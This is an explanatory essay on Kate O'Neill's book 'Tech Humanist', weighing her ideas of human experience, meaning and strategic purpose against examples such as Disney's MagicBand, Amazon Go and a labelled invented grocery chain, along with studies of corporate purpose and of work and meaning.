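# Kate O'Neill's "Tech Humanist" (2018) and its case for human-centric technology

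## The book and its goal of meaningful human experience

*Tech Humanist: How You Can Make Technology Better for Business and Better for Humans* is a business book by the American writer and consultant Kate O'Neill. Her consulting firm, KO Insights, published it on September 24, 2018, according to O'Neill's *Tech Humanist Book Guide*. O'Neill is a linguist by education. According to KO Insights' *About Kate O'Neill*, she built Toshiba America's first intranet (a staff-only website), was one of Netflix's first 100 employees and held its first content management post, and founded an early digital analytics agency. Greg Epstein writes in *Tech Agnostic* (2024) that she grew up Catholic, lost her faith, and is also a humanist in the older sense, someone who seeks a good life without belief in a god.

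The book grew out of "The Tech Humanist Manifesto," a blog post O'Neill published about a year earlier. She wrote the book for business leaders. The publisher's page, KO Insights' *Tech Humanist*, presents the "tech humanist" as a new kind of leader who considers how a company's technology affects people, not only its profits and losses.

In the book, O'Neill argues roughly that people build their own values and assumptions into machines, whether they mean to or not, and that automation then repeats those values for a great many people. Because most technology reaches the public through businesses, she places the responsibility on them. She thinks a company should know its purpose and align its goals with human welfare, so that people benefit as it grows. She calls this view tech humanism and defines it, in a passage of the book that Epstein quotes, as recognizing "that we encode ourselves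 into machines; that what we automate will scale."

The book's humanism is deliberately thin. In the book guide, O'Neill asks readers to agree only that human life "is valuable and worth respecting," with no politics, economics or religion attached. Hardly anyone would refuse, which helps when persuading executives, but two people who both respect human life can still disagree about whether a shop should replace its cashiers. In an interview with Melissa Suzuno, *Kate O'Neill on bringing a human-centered approach to product management* (2020), she added the belief that people still have agency in how technology develops. This gives the idea more content, since anyone who thinks technology takes its own course regardless would have to deny it.

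### One person, several roles

Companies usually study people one role at a time. User experience is what it is like to use a product, and customer experience is what it is like to deal with a seller. Hospitals talk about patient experience, and training firms talk about learner experience. O'Neill prefers the term human experience, meaning what a whole person goes through. In a 2019 podcast interview with Leading Learning, she pointed out that users, customers and patients are the same people at different times.

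A nurse might order groceries through an app at breakfast, type notes into hospital software all day and see her own doctor in the evening. She may give the grocer, the software vendor and the clinic good scores and still go to bed worn out by three systems that each required a password. None of the three companies would learn this from its own survey, because her exhaustion comes from her combined experience as a shopper, a worker and a patient.

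O'Neill's use of "human experience" has broadened over the years. In a passage from her earlier book *Pixels and Place* that appears in KO Insights' *Why "Human Experience" rather than Customer / User Experience?*, she tied the term to "a person's ideal path in interacting with a company." That is still close to customer experience, since it covers only a person's dealings with the company. By 2019 she also wanted to know what people felt when they arrived and when they left.

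*Tech Humanist* also applies the idea of human experience to people other than the customer. In a passage quoted in the review *Tech Humanist Shows How to Make Technology Better* (2020), O'Neill discusses Amazon Go, Amazon's grocery shop without checkouts, and observes that attention to the customer lets everyone overlook the human experience of employees such as cashiers. The cashier's interests conflict with the shopper's, since she may lose her wage so that the shopper can avoid a wait in line. A company could understand the shopper's whole life and still never notice the cashier. If it does notice her, it needs a way to weigh the shopper's gain against her loss, and the phrase "human experience" does not provide one.

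O'Neill applies the same idea to data with the slogan "analytics are people." Analytics are the figures a company compiles about behavior, such as visits, searches, and purchases. She told Leading Learning that she took up the phrase because businesspeople discussed their reports abstractly, without thinking of the people whose behavior they tracked. She jokes that she is a convert from the "Church of the Data Driven." She thinks data can settle small decisions, but for strategy she wants companies to go back to what people are trying to achieve.

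In a conference talk, *Tech Humanism*, O'Neill asks listeners to replace the word "data" with "people" whenever they hear it, so that "We share data with our partners" becomes "We share people with our partners." She admits that this won't always work. In KO Insights' *10 Fundamental Insights about the Tech-Driven Future for Humanity*, a summary of her themes, she adds that companies should treat human data with respect and protect it "excessively," because discretion, like relevance, is a form of respect.

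The slogan is false if taken literally. A purchase record shows that somebody bought a crib, but not for whom or in what state of mind, and an analyst who forgets this will be too confident about the person. O'Neill's plainer version, that most business data is about people, is true and is enough to support a duty of care. It is less useful for deciding what limits to place on data. According to the 2020 review, the book urges companies to become both more agile with data and more protective of it. A company that tries to do both has to decide which uses to give up, how long to keep records and when to ask permission. The slogan may put its managers in a better frame of mind to make those decisions.

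### Why meaning?

O'Neill could have chosen welfare or happiness as the aim of good design. She chose meaning. Her reasoning, as she lays it out in the talk, comes to something like this:

1. Humans crave meaning, and this is what is most fundamental about them.
2. Meaning, at every level, is about what matters.
3. Innovation is about what is going to matter.
4. So designers should judge a technology by what matters to people, now and in the long run, and to as many people as possible.

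O'Neill's example of the third step comes from her early days at Netflix. Each film in the database had a single genre, so a film could be a comedy or a romance but never a romantic comedy. She worked with the database team to let a film belong to several. Two decades later, Netflix's software was offering viewers categories as narrow as Oscar-winning period pieces of the twentieth century, which she says would have been impossible without the earlier change. The story illustrates designing for the distant future well, but O'Neill tells it in hindsight about a decision that paid off, and she offers no test by which the team could have known at the time that it would.

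She gives very little evidence for the first step. "Humans crave meaning. We just do," she writes in the list of ten insights. She reports that when she asks audiences for one word that captures being human, their answers fall into two groups, one about creativity and problem-solving and the other, usually larger, about empathy and love. Neither group is about meaning. She might reply that people who create or love are really looking for meaning, but if every motive counts as a search for meaning, nothing could count against the claim.

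The second step has a different problem. O'Neill, a linguist, uses "meaning" for everything from the sense of words, through relevance, pattern and purpose, to the question of why anyone is here. "What matters" is meant to unite these senses. It fits relevance and purpose well but not the meaning of words, since "the shop opens at nine" means the same thing to someone who will never go there. The argument depends on this point, because the Netflix genres gave viewers meaning in the sense of relevance, while the craving in the first step must be for something weightier if it is to be fundamental to humanity. A company that provides relevance could easily credit itself with providing this weightier kind of meaning.

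O'Neill gave another account of meaning in June 2026, in *What Makes Us Human?*, an episode of the podcast Keen On. When the host told her that her talk of humanism and meaning made her sound like a well-prompted language model, she answered that meaning is not a word but a phenomenon, which arises where bodily experience and language combine. If she is right, this would explain how humans come to find things meaningful at all, but it would not help a designer decide which of two prototypes is more meaningful.

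In KO Insights' *Human Experience = User Experience + Customer Experience + More*, a post from late 2019, O'Neill asks how one would measure fulfillment or "a life well lived," but she does not answer. Companies use substitutes such as satisfaction scores and hours of use. O'Neill gave Suzuno an example that is a good reason to distrust them. Netflix added features that made it effortless to keep watching, viewers binged, and bingeing helped to keep them subscribed. This is success by any measure the company would track. "It's a fun experience," O'Neill said, but she doubted that it was the behavior to encourage. She did not say how one would show that bingeing is bad for people, and a tired parent might consider it the best part of the week.

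Somebody therefore has to decide, and O'Neill comes closest to saying who in KO Insights' *Defining Ethics in AI and Tech*, a later post about whose ethics should go into technology. She writes that no one person or corporation sets the standard and that there is no prescribed set of values. People work it out collectively, through judgment, empathy and continuing dialogue. Elsewhere she asks for diverse project teams, because people overlook viewpoints that are not their own. Her view is a reasonable account of where moral norms come from, but it is hard to use as a procedure. A product manager with a launch next week cannot consult everyone, so in practice the company decides, with whatever range of people it has hired. A diverse team at Amazon might well consider the cashiers, but the cashiers themselves would still have no part in the decision.

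Even if people do crave meaning and everyone knows what it is, it does not follow that meaning is the right goal. People also crave sugar and status, and no one concludes that designers should supply as much of them as possible. O'Neill writes that "when you offer meaning to us, we can't resist it." She intends this as encouragement, but it reads better as a warning, because an offer people cannot resist leaves them little room to choose. She seems to see this danger with chatbots. On Keen On she said that AI companies profit when users think the chatbot cares about them, and she called critical thinking about such exchanges a form of self-defense. Some of those users surely find the conversations meaningful, so if O'Neill is right to object, honesty and autonomy have to limit the pursuit of meaning.

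O'Neill does not rank values such as safety, fairness and autonomy. She could reply that they all matter, so a designer who aims at what matters is already aiming at them. That is consistent with her definition, but "meaning" would then include everything worth having, and it would not help a designer choose between a safer product and one that gives users more autonomy. Her other formula, "the best futures for the most people," does look like a rule for choosing, but it favors the larger group, so it would put shoppers ahead of cashiers because there are always more shoppers.

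*Can AI Generate Meaning In Our Lives*, an IAI TV essay on meaningful work, argues that work gives people a sense of being somebody when freedom, autonomy and dignity structure it. On this view, a company should secure those goods first, and meaning may follow. That order is more promising, at least for work. It is also more practical, because a company can find out whether a worker may refuse a task, or whether a customer can cancel a subscription, far more easily than whether either of them is fulfilled.

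### Work and "Universal Basic Meaning"

"Tech Humanist" addresses work, the hardest case for O'Neill's view. Besides pay, she writes, jobs give people a sense of accomplishment, of having solved problems, provided for a family, made a contribution and been worth something. She argues that companies that automate should therefore consider the experiences they displace as well as the ones they create. If human work disappeared, people would have to find that meaning elsewhere. O'Neill concludes that "we need a better answer" but does not offer one.

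She tried to give one later in *Universal Basic Meaning*, a KO Insights post that quotes this passage. The name plays on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not. O'Neill argues that such a payment would replace wages but not identity, and that surnames like Baker and Carpenter show how long people have taken their identity from their trade. She therefore proposes some "replacement, or reinforcement" for the meaning that work provides, which people would find in the experiences around them. She wants it to enrich jobs and everything else people do, not to replace jobs.

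O'Neill worries about how companies choose what to automate. They pick the tedious and repetitive tasks, and each choice is sensible. But as automated encounters fill more of the day, people may end up living among systems built around tedium. She therefore advises companies to "automate the meaningful too."

O'Neill's advice is that an automated encounter should be worth something to the person who goes through it. She does not mean that machines should take over work such as teaching, which would deprive teachers of a source of meaning. For example, if a hospital replaced its reception desk with a check-in screen, a tedious version would collect only a name and an insurance number. A better one might recognize that the patient has come for biopsy results and call a nurse over. O'Neill would presumably approve of the second version, although its meaning would come from the nurse. She returned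 to the theme in December 2025 on the podcast AI and the Future of Work, in the episode *Inside the Tech Humanist Playbook*, where she discussed how companies could build meaning into automated experiences and avoid "automated bureaucracy."

Universal Basic Meaning is barely developed as a policy. Income is measurable, so a government can set an amount, pay it and check that it arrived. O'Neill does not say who would provide basic meaning, what the minimum would be, or where people could complain if they received too little. Her ten insights include a more practical suggestion, and an outsider could at least check whether a company had followed it. She proposes that companies put some of their gains from automation into job training, better customer experiences and basic income experiments, and move people into higher-value roles where they can.

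Whether well-designed experiences could stand in for a job depends partly on how much meaning people get from work. The economist Daniel Susskind reviewed the research on this in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023) and found the connection between work and meaning much less clear than people suppose. In a survey of seventeen advanced economies, 25 percent of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gave their lives meaning. In American surveys, about half of workers say they get a sense of identity from their job, and almost 70 percent are either not engaged in their work or actively disengaged from it. Nearly 40 percent of people in Britain think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. O'Neill's statement that "we derive a tremendous amount of meaning from our work" is therefore true of many people, but many others would lose little meaning if they lost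 their jobs. The connection isn't permanent either, since Plato and Aristotle, as Susskind recalls, thought a craftsman's life unfit for a citizen.

All this supports O'Neill up to a point, since if people have not always found meaning in work, they might find it elsewhere. Some of the research that Susskind surveys suggests that workers are more satisfied when they have autonomy, a sense of competence, good relations with colleagues and fair treatment. A good choir or football club can offer all of these to unpaid members.

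The evidence from unemployment is less encouraging. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill had closed. By 1932 three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. Although the villagers had more free time and some meaningful experiences were still available to them, they borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and stopped going to cultural events. Later studies have found that unemployment lowers well-being substantially even after researchers allow for the lost income.

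This evidence is limited. Marienthal was poor, and its people had lost their jobs in a society that expected them to work. Susskind notes that many of the later studies rely on unrepresentative samples or simple correlations, and he doubts that findings from today's world would apply to one in which most adults had no job. People might cope much better if none of their neighbors worked either.

Still, O'Neill's own list of what work provides reveals a problem that better data would not solve. Accomplishment, contribution and providing for a family are things people do, mostly for somebody who needs them done, whereas a designed experience is something a person receives. A choir could replace part of a lost job because its members do the singing and notice when someone is missing. It is hard to see how a thoughtfully designed check-in screen, or a whole city of them, could do the same.

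Susskind argues that if lost income is the whole problem, a basic income may be enough, but if work is a source of meaning that nothing else can supply, there is a case for governments to guarantee jobs. O'Neill's proposal depends on other sources of meaning being able to replace work. According to Lucas Scripter's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026), a common response to worries about automation is that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. O'Neill has been less sure. In KO Insights' *The Great Resignation and the human future of work*, a post about the record numbers of Americans who quit their jobs in 2021, she repeated that work is only one source of meaning among many, but admitted that "big questions" remained about what it means to accomplish and contribute apart from earning a living.

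## Aligning business objectives with human outcomes

O'Neill's tool for making a company's technology serve what matters to people is strategic purpose, a short statement of why the company exists. She calls it the shape that meaning takes in business. In an interview with Leading Learning, she recommended three to five words, with a maximum of seven, and said the statement should guide the company's decisions, priorities and spending.

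O'Neill thinks many companies start with whatever technology is in the headlines, instead of a purpose, and then look for a use for it. A hospital might buy a chatbot because its managers have heard about chatbots. If they started with the purpose of getting patients home sooner, they would first ask what keeps patients in their beds, and they might discover that the pharmacy is slow on weekends. Starting with a purpose is good advice even for a company with no interest in humanism.

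### Disney and the MagicBand

O'Neill's standard example is Disney's theme parks, whose purpose she gives as "create magical experiences." In 2013 Disney began public tests of the MagicBand, a rubber wristband with a radio chip. According to Liss's *Magic Bands*, visitors use it to open their hotel rooms, enter the park, buy food and get priority access to rides. Theme Park Tourist puts the cost of the whole system, known as MyMagic+, at $1 billion, including the readers and a website for reserving rides. Rosen (2020), in *How workplace technology will get more human*, quotes O'Neill as saying that this investment "makes sense because it aligns with the purpose."

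The band also contains a transmitter that sends out an identifying number, so Disney's equipment can recognize a visitor who has not tapped anything. RFID Journal's *MagicBands Bring Convenience, New Services to Walt Disney World* explains that Disney at first used this only for ride photographs. A reader near a ride's camera picked up the number, and software matched the photograph to the visitor, who could then buy it. Disney later used the transmitter in restaurants. According to a *Wired* passage reposted by Jeff, a contributor to the fan site CoasterBuzz, the radio reaches more than 40 feet. In the restaurant it describes, a hostess knows that a family is coming when they are a few paces away, the kitchen starts on the meal they ordered in advance, and receivers in the table and ceiling work out where they have sat down.

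Visitors got something in return for their data. A student essay on Harvard's D3 website cites Disney's claim that the system cut waits at the turnstiles by 30 percent, and adds that staff could greet guests by name and wish them a happy birthday. Another essay on the site, *Disney's Magical Big Data Transformation*, credits the investment with raising attendance even as prices rose. That is harder to establish, since attendance might have risen anyway.

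Disney's statement "create magical experiences" could have ruled out a wristband that was ugly or kept failing at the hotel door, because visitors would notice and the magic would be gone. It is much less useful against harms that visitors don't notice, such as a company keeping records of where their children went all day. It may even encourage such harms. A magic trick works because the audience can't see how it is done, so a designer who takes the statement seriously has a reason to hide the tracking and to avoid anything that would reveal it, such as a privacy notice at the restaurant table.

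The three-word statement also leaves open who gets the magic, so it fits both a free system and a paid one. Disney used to let visitors reserve shorter waits for free through FastPass+. In 2021 it replaced this with Genie+, which charged for a similar privilege. WDWMagic's *Disney names new Chief Digital and Technology Officer* reports that Genie+ helped the American parks to their highest revenue on record. A family that pays may well have a more magical day, but those who cannot afford it wait in the ordinary line and watch others go ahead.

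O'Neill's example is a project that Disney approved, and she told her webinar audience that the company's aims "could be articulated as" creating magical experiences. It is easy to find three words that fit a past decision. These words would also fit a billion-dollar roller coaster and, presumably, most of the more than 400 products and experiences that Disney Experiences (2024) counts in its digital portfolio. A better test of a purpose statement is which profitable projects the company would turn down because of it. If managers can't name any, the statement won't protect anyone, though it may still help them explain their choices to staff.

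### The argument for alignment

Strategic purpose is meant to serve a larger aim, which O'Neill calls alignment between business and human outcomes. By human outcomes she means the effects of a product or policy on people's lives, including people who never buy anything from the company. O'Neill sets out the argument most clearly in her keynote for the search company Lucidworks:

1. The data that businesses collect, such as purchases and transactions, largely describes human experiences.
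2. Analytics are people.
3. Technology mostly reaches the public in order to fulfill some business objective.
4. So if companies align their incentives with human outcomes, and use technology to amplify that alignment, their success will bring humanity with it.

The first two premises amount to her point that business data is about people. The third is her reason for addressing executives. It is broadly true, although governments and universities also provide plenty of technology to the public.

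This argument does not show that anyone's incentives are aligned with human outcomes, or that they could be. It concludes that if a company earns money only by doing people good, its growth does people good, which is almost true by definition. The third premise, that technology spreads because it serves business objectives, also implies that technology will spread when those objectives are bad for people. The argument therefore depends on whether companies can arrange to earn money only by doing people good, and it does not explain how they could.

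O'Neill's wording obscures some of the difficulty of alignment. In the keynote she speaks of aligning "business incentives," but in the book, as quoted in her guide, she wants business objectives and human objectives to be "as aligned as possible." A chief executive can rewrite a company's objectives quickly, but its incentives come mostly from customers, competitors, investors and the law. A company that adopts humane objectives while its incentives stay the same will face steady pressure to go back to what is profitable.

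In the keynote, O'Neill suggests that companies look at the United Nations' seventeen Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and providing good education. She thinks almost any company can find a suitable goal and build its strategy around it. This at least gives managers a list they did not write, but they still choose from it. A retailer replacing its cashiers could choose the goal about industry and innovation and skip the one about decent work.

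### An invented retailer

Suppose a grocery chain has sales of $400 million a year and employs 500 cashiers, who each cost $36,000 a year. (These numbers are invented.) The chain installs automated checkouts and cuts 300 cashier jobs, which saves $10.8 million a year. The machines cost $4.8 million a year to run, so the chain is $6 million a year better off.

The chain could keep the $6 million, or it could follow O'Neill's advice and spend part of it on its workers and its service. It might take back 50 of the 300 workers as floor staff, who would help customers find things and advise them on what to cook. With training and slightly better pay, they would cost $40,000 each, or $2 million a year.

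Whether this pays depends on how much more customers buy. If the chain keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it needs $8 million in extra sales, a 2 percent increase, to recover the $2 million. The other 250 cashiers are still out of work. Retraining them at $4,000 each would be a one-time cost of $1 million.

| What the chain does | Gain in the first year |
|---|---|
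| Keeps the whole saving | $6 million |
| Adds 50 floor staff, and sales rise 1 percent | $5 million |
| Adds 50 floor staff, and sales rise 3 percent | $7 million |
| Adds the staff and retrains the other 250, and sales rise 1 percent | $4 million |
| Adds the staff and retrains the other 250, and sales rise 3 percent | $6 million |

If sales rise 3 percent, the floor staff are a good investment, and a chain that cared only about profit would hire them too. If sales rise 1 percent, the chain loses money on them, even though O'Neill said in the webinar Rosen reported on that companies "won't lose money" by putting more meaning into what they do.

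The retraining is different because no plausible increase in sales would cover its cost. The 250 people who take the course will work for someone else, so the benefit goes to them and their new employers. The chain might gain a little in reputation or find it easier to hire later, but it is mostly giving money away. In the last row of the table, what the floor staff earn for the chain covers this cost. The chain ends up no worse off than if it had kept the whole saving, though it would make another million by skipping the course.

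In this example, alignment works best for the customers and the 50 cashiers the chain can use, and worst for the people automation hurts most. Competition makes alignment harder, because a rival of the same size that kept its whole $6 million could cut its prices by 1.5 percent, and grocery shoppers notice prices. If a law made both chains pay for retraining, neither would be at a disadvantage for doing it.

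O'Neill also makes a more modest claim that holds up despite all this. She says companies that stop to work out their purpose often find they are paying for duplicate systems or for projects that no longer make sense, and that ending these can cover the cost of the exercise. That seems likely enough for a large company. But this is an argument for cutting waste, and a company could save a great deal this way without improving anyone's life.

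### Does purpose pay?

In a passage from the book, quoted in *Tech Humanist Shows How to Make Technology Better*, O'Neill also argues that purpose gives a company focus, priorities and "clarity of direction," which eventually bring growth and profit.

The best-known test of this idea is *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (2019), by the business scholars Claudine Gartenberg, Andrea Prat and George Serafeim. They measured purpose using almost 500,000 survey responses in which employees of 429 American companies described their workplaces between 2006 and 2011, rather than mission statements, which any company can write. They combined the answers to questions such as whether the work had special meaning and was "not just a job," then compared the resulting scores with the companies' later accounting results and stock returns.

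Purpose alone had no relationship with financial performance. The researchers then divided the high-purpose companies into those where employees reported strong camaraderie and those where employees said that management made its expectations clear and knew where the company was going. Only the companies that combined purpose with clarity performed better financially afterward, even when the researchers accounted for their existing performance. The connection came from the answers of middle managers and professional staff, not those of senior executives or hourly workers.

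This gives O'Neill's argument some support, since clarity of direction is the mechanism she proposes. It also suggests that her advice could fail if executives love a slogan that middle managers cannot use. "Create magical experiences" could give a company clear direction or none, depending on what managers do with it.

The study does not prove that purpose causes success. Employees of a thriving company may more easily feel proud of their work and believe that their bosses know what they are doing, and controlling for current performance removes only part of this problem. The companies had also applied for a ranking of the best places to work, so they were probably not typical. A more serious problem for O'Neill is that the researchers measured purpose by how employees felt about their work. The pharmacist and the store manager at the invented grocery chain could find their work full of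 meaning while the cashiers were losing their jobs. Even a perfect link between this kind of purpose and profit would not show whether the company was good for its customers or for the people it had let go.

In a later study, *Corporate Purpose in Public and Private Firms* (2022), Gartenberg and Serafeim used surveys of about 1.5 million employees at more than a thousand American companies to compare companies by ownership. Employees' sense of purpose was weaker at companies listed on the stock market than at private ones. Gartenberg and Serafeim cannot rule out that other differences between the two kinds of company explain this result. But if owners do affect purpose, a chief executive who wants to follow *Tech Humanist* may not be free to do so.

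### Can companies reform themselves?

In May 2018, Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel published an essay in the *Guardian* called "Why Silicon Valley can't fix itself." It criticized the Center for Humane Technology, a group led by the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris, which argued that apps were exploiting people's psychological weaknesses and that better design could stop this. Tarnoff and Weigel called the group's outlook "tech humanism," so their essay can be mistaken for a review of O'Neill's book, which came out a few months later.

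One of their two main objections was philosophical. The reformers wanted to bring technology back into line with human nature, but the critics argued that people have always made tools and been changed by them, so there is no untouched human nature to return to. This does little to weaken O'Neill's case, because she thinks people build themselves into their machines.

Tarnoff and Weigel also objected that treating the problem as bad design leaves power with the companies, which can fix their apps, remain as large and as free from public control as before, and perhaps even profit. Mark Zuckerberg had recently adopted the reformers' phrase "time well spent" and promised that Facebook would encourage more meaningful interactions, which Tarnoff and Weigel thought could be good for its advertising business. They wanted ordinary people to have a say in what technology companies do, rather than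 wait for the companies to become kinder. In *Silicon Inquiry*, Liu (2018), a former Google developer, argued that the companies' employees should organize to gain that power from within.

O'Neill writes in "Tech Humanist" that the future of humanity depends on "benevolent businesses," but someone who depends on a benevolent employer has no protection when the next chief executive is less benevolent. The cashiers in the example get their retraining only if the chain chooses to pay for it, whereas a union contract or a law would let them insist on it.

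O'Neill partly concedes the point when she writes, commenting on testimony to Congress by Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, that it is "much harder to retro fit meaningful human outcomes around profit driven objectives" than to do the reverse. This is sound advice for someone starting a company. But the companies with the most influence over people's lives started long ago, most of them with profit-driven objectives, and her remark is a reason to doubt that voluntary reform will change them much.

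O'Neill isn't opposed to regulation. In April 2019 the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* published an interview with her under a headline that KO Insights translates as "It is necessary to inspect algorithms and regulate technology companies." Regulation would fit her argument better than her keynote suggests, because the hard part of that argument is changing companies' incentives, and laws can do this for a whole industry at once. Critics of voluntary reform could accept her conditional conclusion and say that governments should meet the condition.

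There is also a case for reform from inside companies. Gavet (2020), a former executive at the online travel company Priceline, agreed that regulators had much to do about the worst excesses of big technology companies, but thought the industry would not solve its "empathy crisis" until it rebuilt itself internally. It is easier to write a law that requires a store to pay for retraining than one that makes a designer consider how a tired nurse will cope with another password.

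O'Neill's most useful answer came in 2026, in KO Insights' *The Anthropic Test*, an article about a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic, which had a contract reportedly worth about $200 million, refused to let the department use its systems for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on "any lawful use." When Anthropic held out, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop doing business with it, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, labeled it a supply chain risk. O'Neill concluded that legality is "a floor, not a strategy." She advises companies to choose three to five uses that they will refuse to support even when these are legal and profitable, give a reason for each, publish them, write them into contracts, and rehearse what they would do if a powerful customer objected.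 She also asks companies to map who could be harmed, including employees and communities as well as users.

These non-negotiables address the main weakness of strategic purpose by giving managers grounds to say no. A rule such as "we do not keep records of where children go" would have given Disney a reason to limit its tracking, which "create magical experiences" did not. An outsider could also check whether Disney had followed the rule. But the company still chooses its own limits, and nothing in the checklist stops it from choosing ones that don't require it to give anything up.

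The dispute also complicates the case for public control. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) treats it as a sign of gridlock in AI governance and of how far the administration would go to make technology companies comply. Anthropic wanted the stricter limits and the government wanted them removed, so more government power over companies would not by itself have protected anyone from surveillance. The company's refusal was not enough either, since O'Neill reports that OpenAI signed a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks instead. Anthropic had set its limits in advance, as O'Neill recommends, but it needed a court to protect it from punishment for keeping them. In late March a federal court found the department's threats and punitive measures unlawful and blocked them with a preliminary injunction, according to Business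 Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*.

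## Automation and AI as amplifiers of a company's values

O'Neill cares what a company puts into its technology because she thinks automation magnifies it. She adapts a rule attributed to Bill Gates, that automation magnifies the efficiency of an efficient operation and the inefficiency of an inefficient one. In slides for her 2019 UX Australia talk, *The Design of Meaning for the Future of Humanity*, she writes that automation magnifies the meaning of a meaningful experience and the absurdity of an absurd one, which she calls "absurdity at scale."

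The original rule is mostly arithmetic. If a clerk sends out 100 bills a day and gets two wrong, software that follows the same procedure for 10,000 bills will get 200 wrong. The software can also make mistakes the clerk would catch. She would throw away a bill for $0.00, but the software would mail it and then send a late notice.

Automating an act can remove some of its meaning. A widow might keep a letter of condolence that her bank manager wrote by hand, partly because the manager took the trouble to write it. If the bank's software sent the same words to every bereaved customer, most would recognize a form letter. O'Neill's advice to automate the meaningful therefore works best where the value doesn't depend on anyone's effort, as with an automatic warning that two medicines are dangerous together.

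### Intentions, values and what a company builds

The claim that technology amplifies a company's values is easy to confuse with the claims that it amplifies the company's intentions or whatever the company actually builds.

Suppose a phone company wants to hire call-center staff fairly. It removes names and ethnicity from the applications and trains software on its own records to predict who will stay at least a year. In those records, people with long commutes quit sooner, so the software passes 60 percent of applicants who live nearby and 20 percent of those who live far away. Rents near the office are high, and three-quarters of the white applicants live nearby but only a quarter of the black applicants do. The software therefore passes 50 percent of the white applicants and 30 percent of the black applicants.

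The company intended to be fair and sincerely valued equality, but the software instead amplified a preference for people who live near the office. If whatever the software does counts as proof of the company's real values, the claim that technology amplifies values can never be wrong and can't help anyone foresee problems. The same difficulty arises if one insists that the company must really have valued low turnover more because that is what it had the software predict.

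"Machines are what we encode of ourselves," O'Neill said in her Lucidworks keynote, and she included biases as well as values. Since people can have biases without knowing it, her statement fits the claim about what a company builds, and adds that the contents come from people. It does not support the claim about intentions. Yet she then asked why we would not encode "our best selves," which makes encoding sound like a choice. The phone company did try to encode its best self, but it failed to compare the pass rates before it turned the software on.

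The definition of tech humanism that Epstein quotes from the book is more helpful here because it ends with the need "to be aware of what we encode and scale." The word "ourselves" still doesn't quite fit, since the bias in this example came from the housing market. O'Neill recommends diverse teams because, as she puts it in KO Insights' list of ten insights, "algorithms contain our biases." A colleague who took two buses to work might well have asked about commutes, but someone would still have had to check the numbers.

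### Amazon Go

Amazon Go is O'Neill's main example of absurdity at scale. A shopper scanned a phone app code at the gate, took what she wanted and left, and Amazon charged her for it. In 2024 Amazon explained that the system gives each shopper a temporary number linked to a payment method, detects when a hand touches a product on the shelf, and adds the product to that shopper's virtual cart. The number disappears when she leaves. According to Progressive Grocer's *Amazon Go VPs Share Big Challenges of Cashierless Concept*, the system had trouble early on tracking more than 20 people at a time, or products moved from their usual place.

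O'Neill says the app told new users not to take products off the shelf for anyone else, because the system charged whoever took them. She saw the instruction as a threat to an ordinary kindness. She has asked audiences in Australia, India, China and elsewhere whether they have ever taken something down from a shelf for another shopper, and she says nearly everyone has. She also likes to mention a scene in the film *Double Indemnity* in which a man conspiring to cover up a murder stops to hand a woman some baby food from a high shelf.

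From this she infers that shoppers could unlearn helping. They would stop getting things down from shelves for each other in Amazon Go, Amazon would make its model dominant in retail, and people would carry the new habit into other shops. Eventually they might not help each other at all. O'Neill admits that this may sound like hyperbole, but defends it with the principle that "experience at scale is culture."

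The instruction is the best-supported part of O'Neill's argument, although it forbids less than she suggests. A shopper could still tell a stranger where to find the rice. Whether people obeyed it is less certain, since few of us read an app's welcome screens closely. Shoppers would probably learn the rule better from being charged for a stranger's baby food.

The habit is also unlikely to spread to other shops while those shops still have cashiers. People adjust to their setting, as when they whisper in a library and shout at a football match an hour later, and someone who refuses to help because of a billing problem has no reason to refuse where the problem doesn't exist. O'Neill's best answer is that other kinds of shop would become rare, so children might grow up without ever seeing a stranger reach something down for someone else. That is plausible, but it makes the argument depend heavily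 on her forecast about retail. A general decline in helping would need another cause, because no billing system discourages people from giving directions or carrying strollers up stairs.

The principle is ambiguous, because in KO Insights' list O'Neill writes both that experience at scale "changes culture" and that it "is culture." If culture is simply what very many people experience, Amazon could change it by opening enough shops, without making anyone less kind. If she means that a common experience changes how people treat each other elsewhere, she is making a causal claim that needs evidence. Researchers could test it by having someone ask for help with a high shelf in ordinary supermarkets before and after an Amazon Go opened nearby, and comparing the results with those from a neighborhood without one. The anthropologist Sally Applin shares O'Neill's worry, as the title of her essay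 *Amazon Go and the Erosion of Supermarket Sociability* shows.

*Tech Humanist Shows How to Make Technology Better* quotes a passage from the book in which O'Neill asks, "For whom is Amazon Go a benefit?" She points to the threat to cashiers' jobs, and she argues that automation also widens inequality because its gains go disproportionately to people who already have money to invest. Amazon's 2024 account gives her some support. The company told retailers that the technology could reduce their operating costs and let shops open at night without staff. It also said that employees could move to "higher-value tasks," though this would help only those who kept their jobs.

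### What became of the stores

In the keynote, O'Neill said that Amazon had talked of expanding the Amazon Go model to 2,000 locations by the end of 2021, and she predicted that it would become "the dominant model of retail." In January 2026, Amazon announced that it would close all its Amazon Go stores. GeekWire reported that 15 remained and that 57 Amazon Fresh supermarkets would also close, most of them within a week.

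Amazon said it had not yet created "a truly distinctive customer experience with the right economic model" for large-scale expansion. The retail analyst Neil Saunders said more bluntly in Axios' *Amazon closing Fresh and Go stores as it expands Whole Foods* (2026) that neither chain had given shoppers anything clearly different.

The technology, called Just Walk Out, has done better than the stores. Amazon counted more than 140 locations where other companies used it in 2024, and more than 360 in five countries by 2026. These locations include hospitals and sports arenas, where people buy a few things in a hurry. Amazon said in 2024 that customers preferred its Dash Cart, a shopping cart that identifies the products and shows a running total, for the big weekly grocery trip.

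How much human labor the stores needed is harder to establish. In 2024 Amazon denied reports that people, supposedly in India, were watching shoppers remotely. It said its employees labeled real and computer-generated shopping data to improve the system, but did not watch live video to produce receipts. Amazon gave no figure in that statement for how much labeling they did. Even by Amazon's account, a shop without cashiers depended on workers whom shoppers never saw, and O'Neill's question about who benefits should include them.

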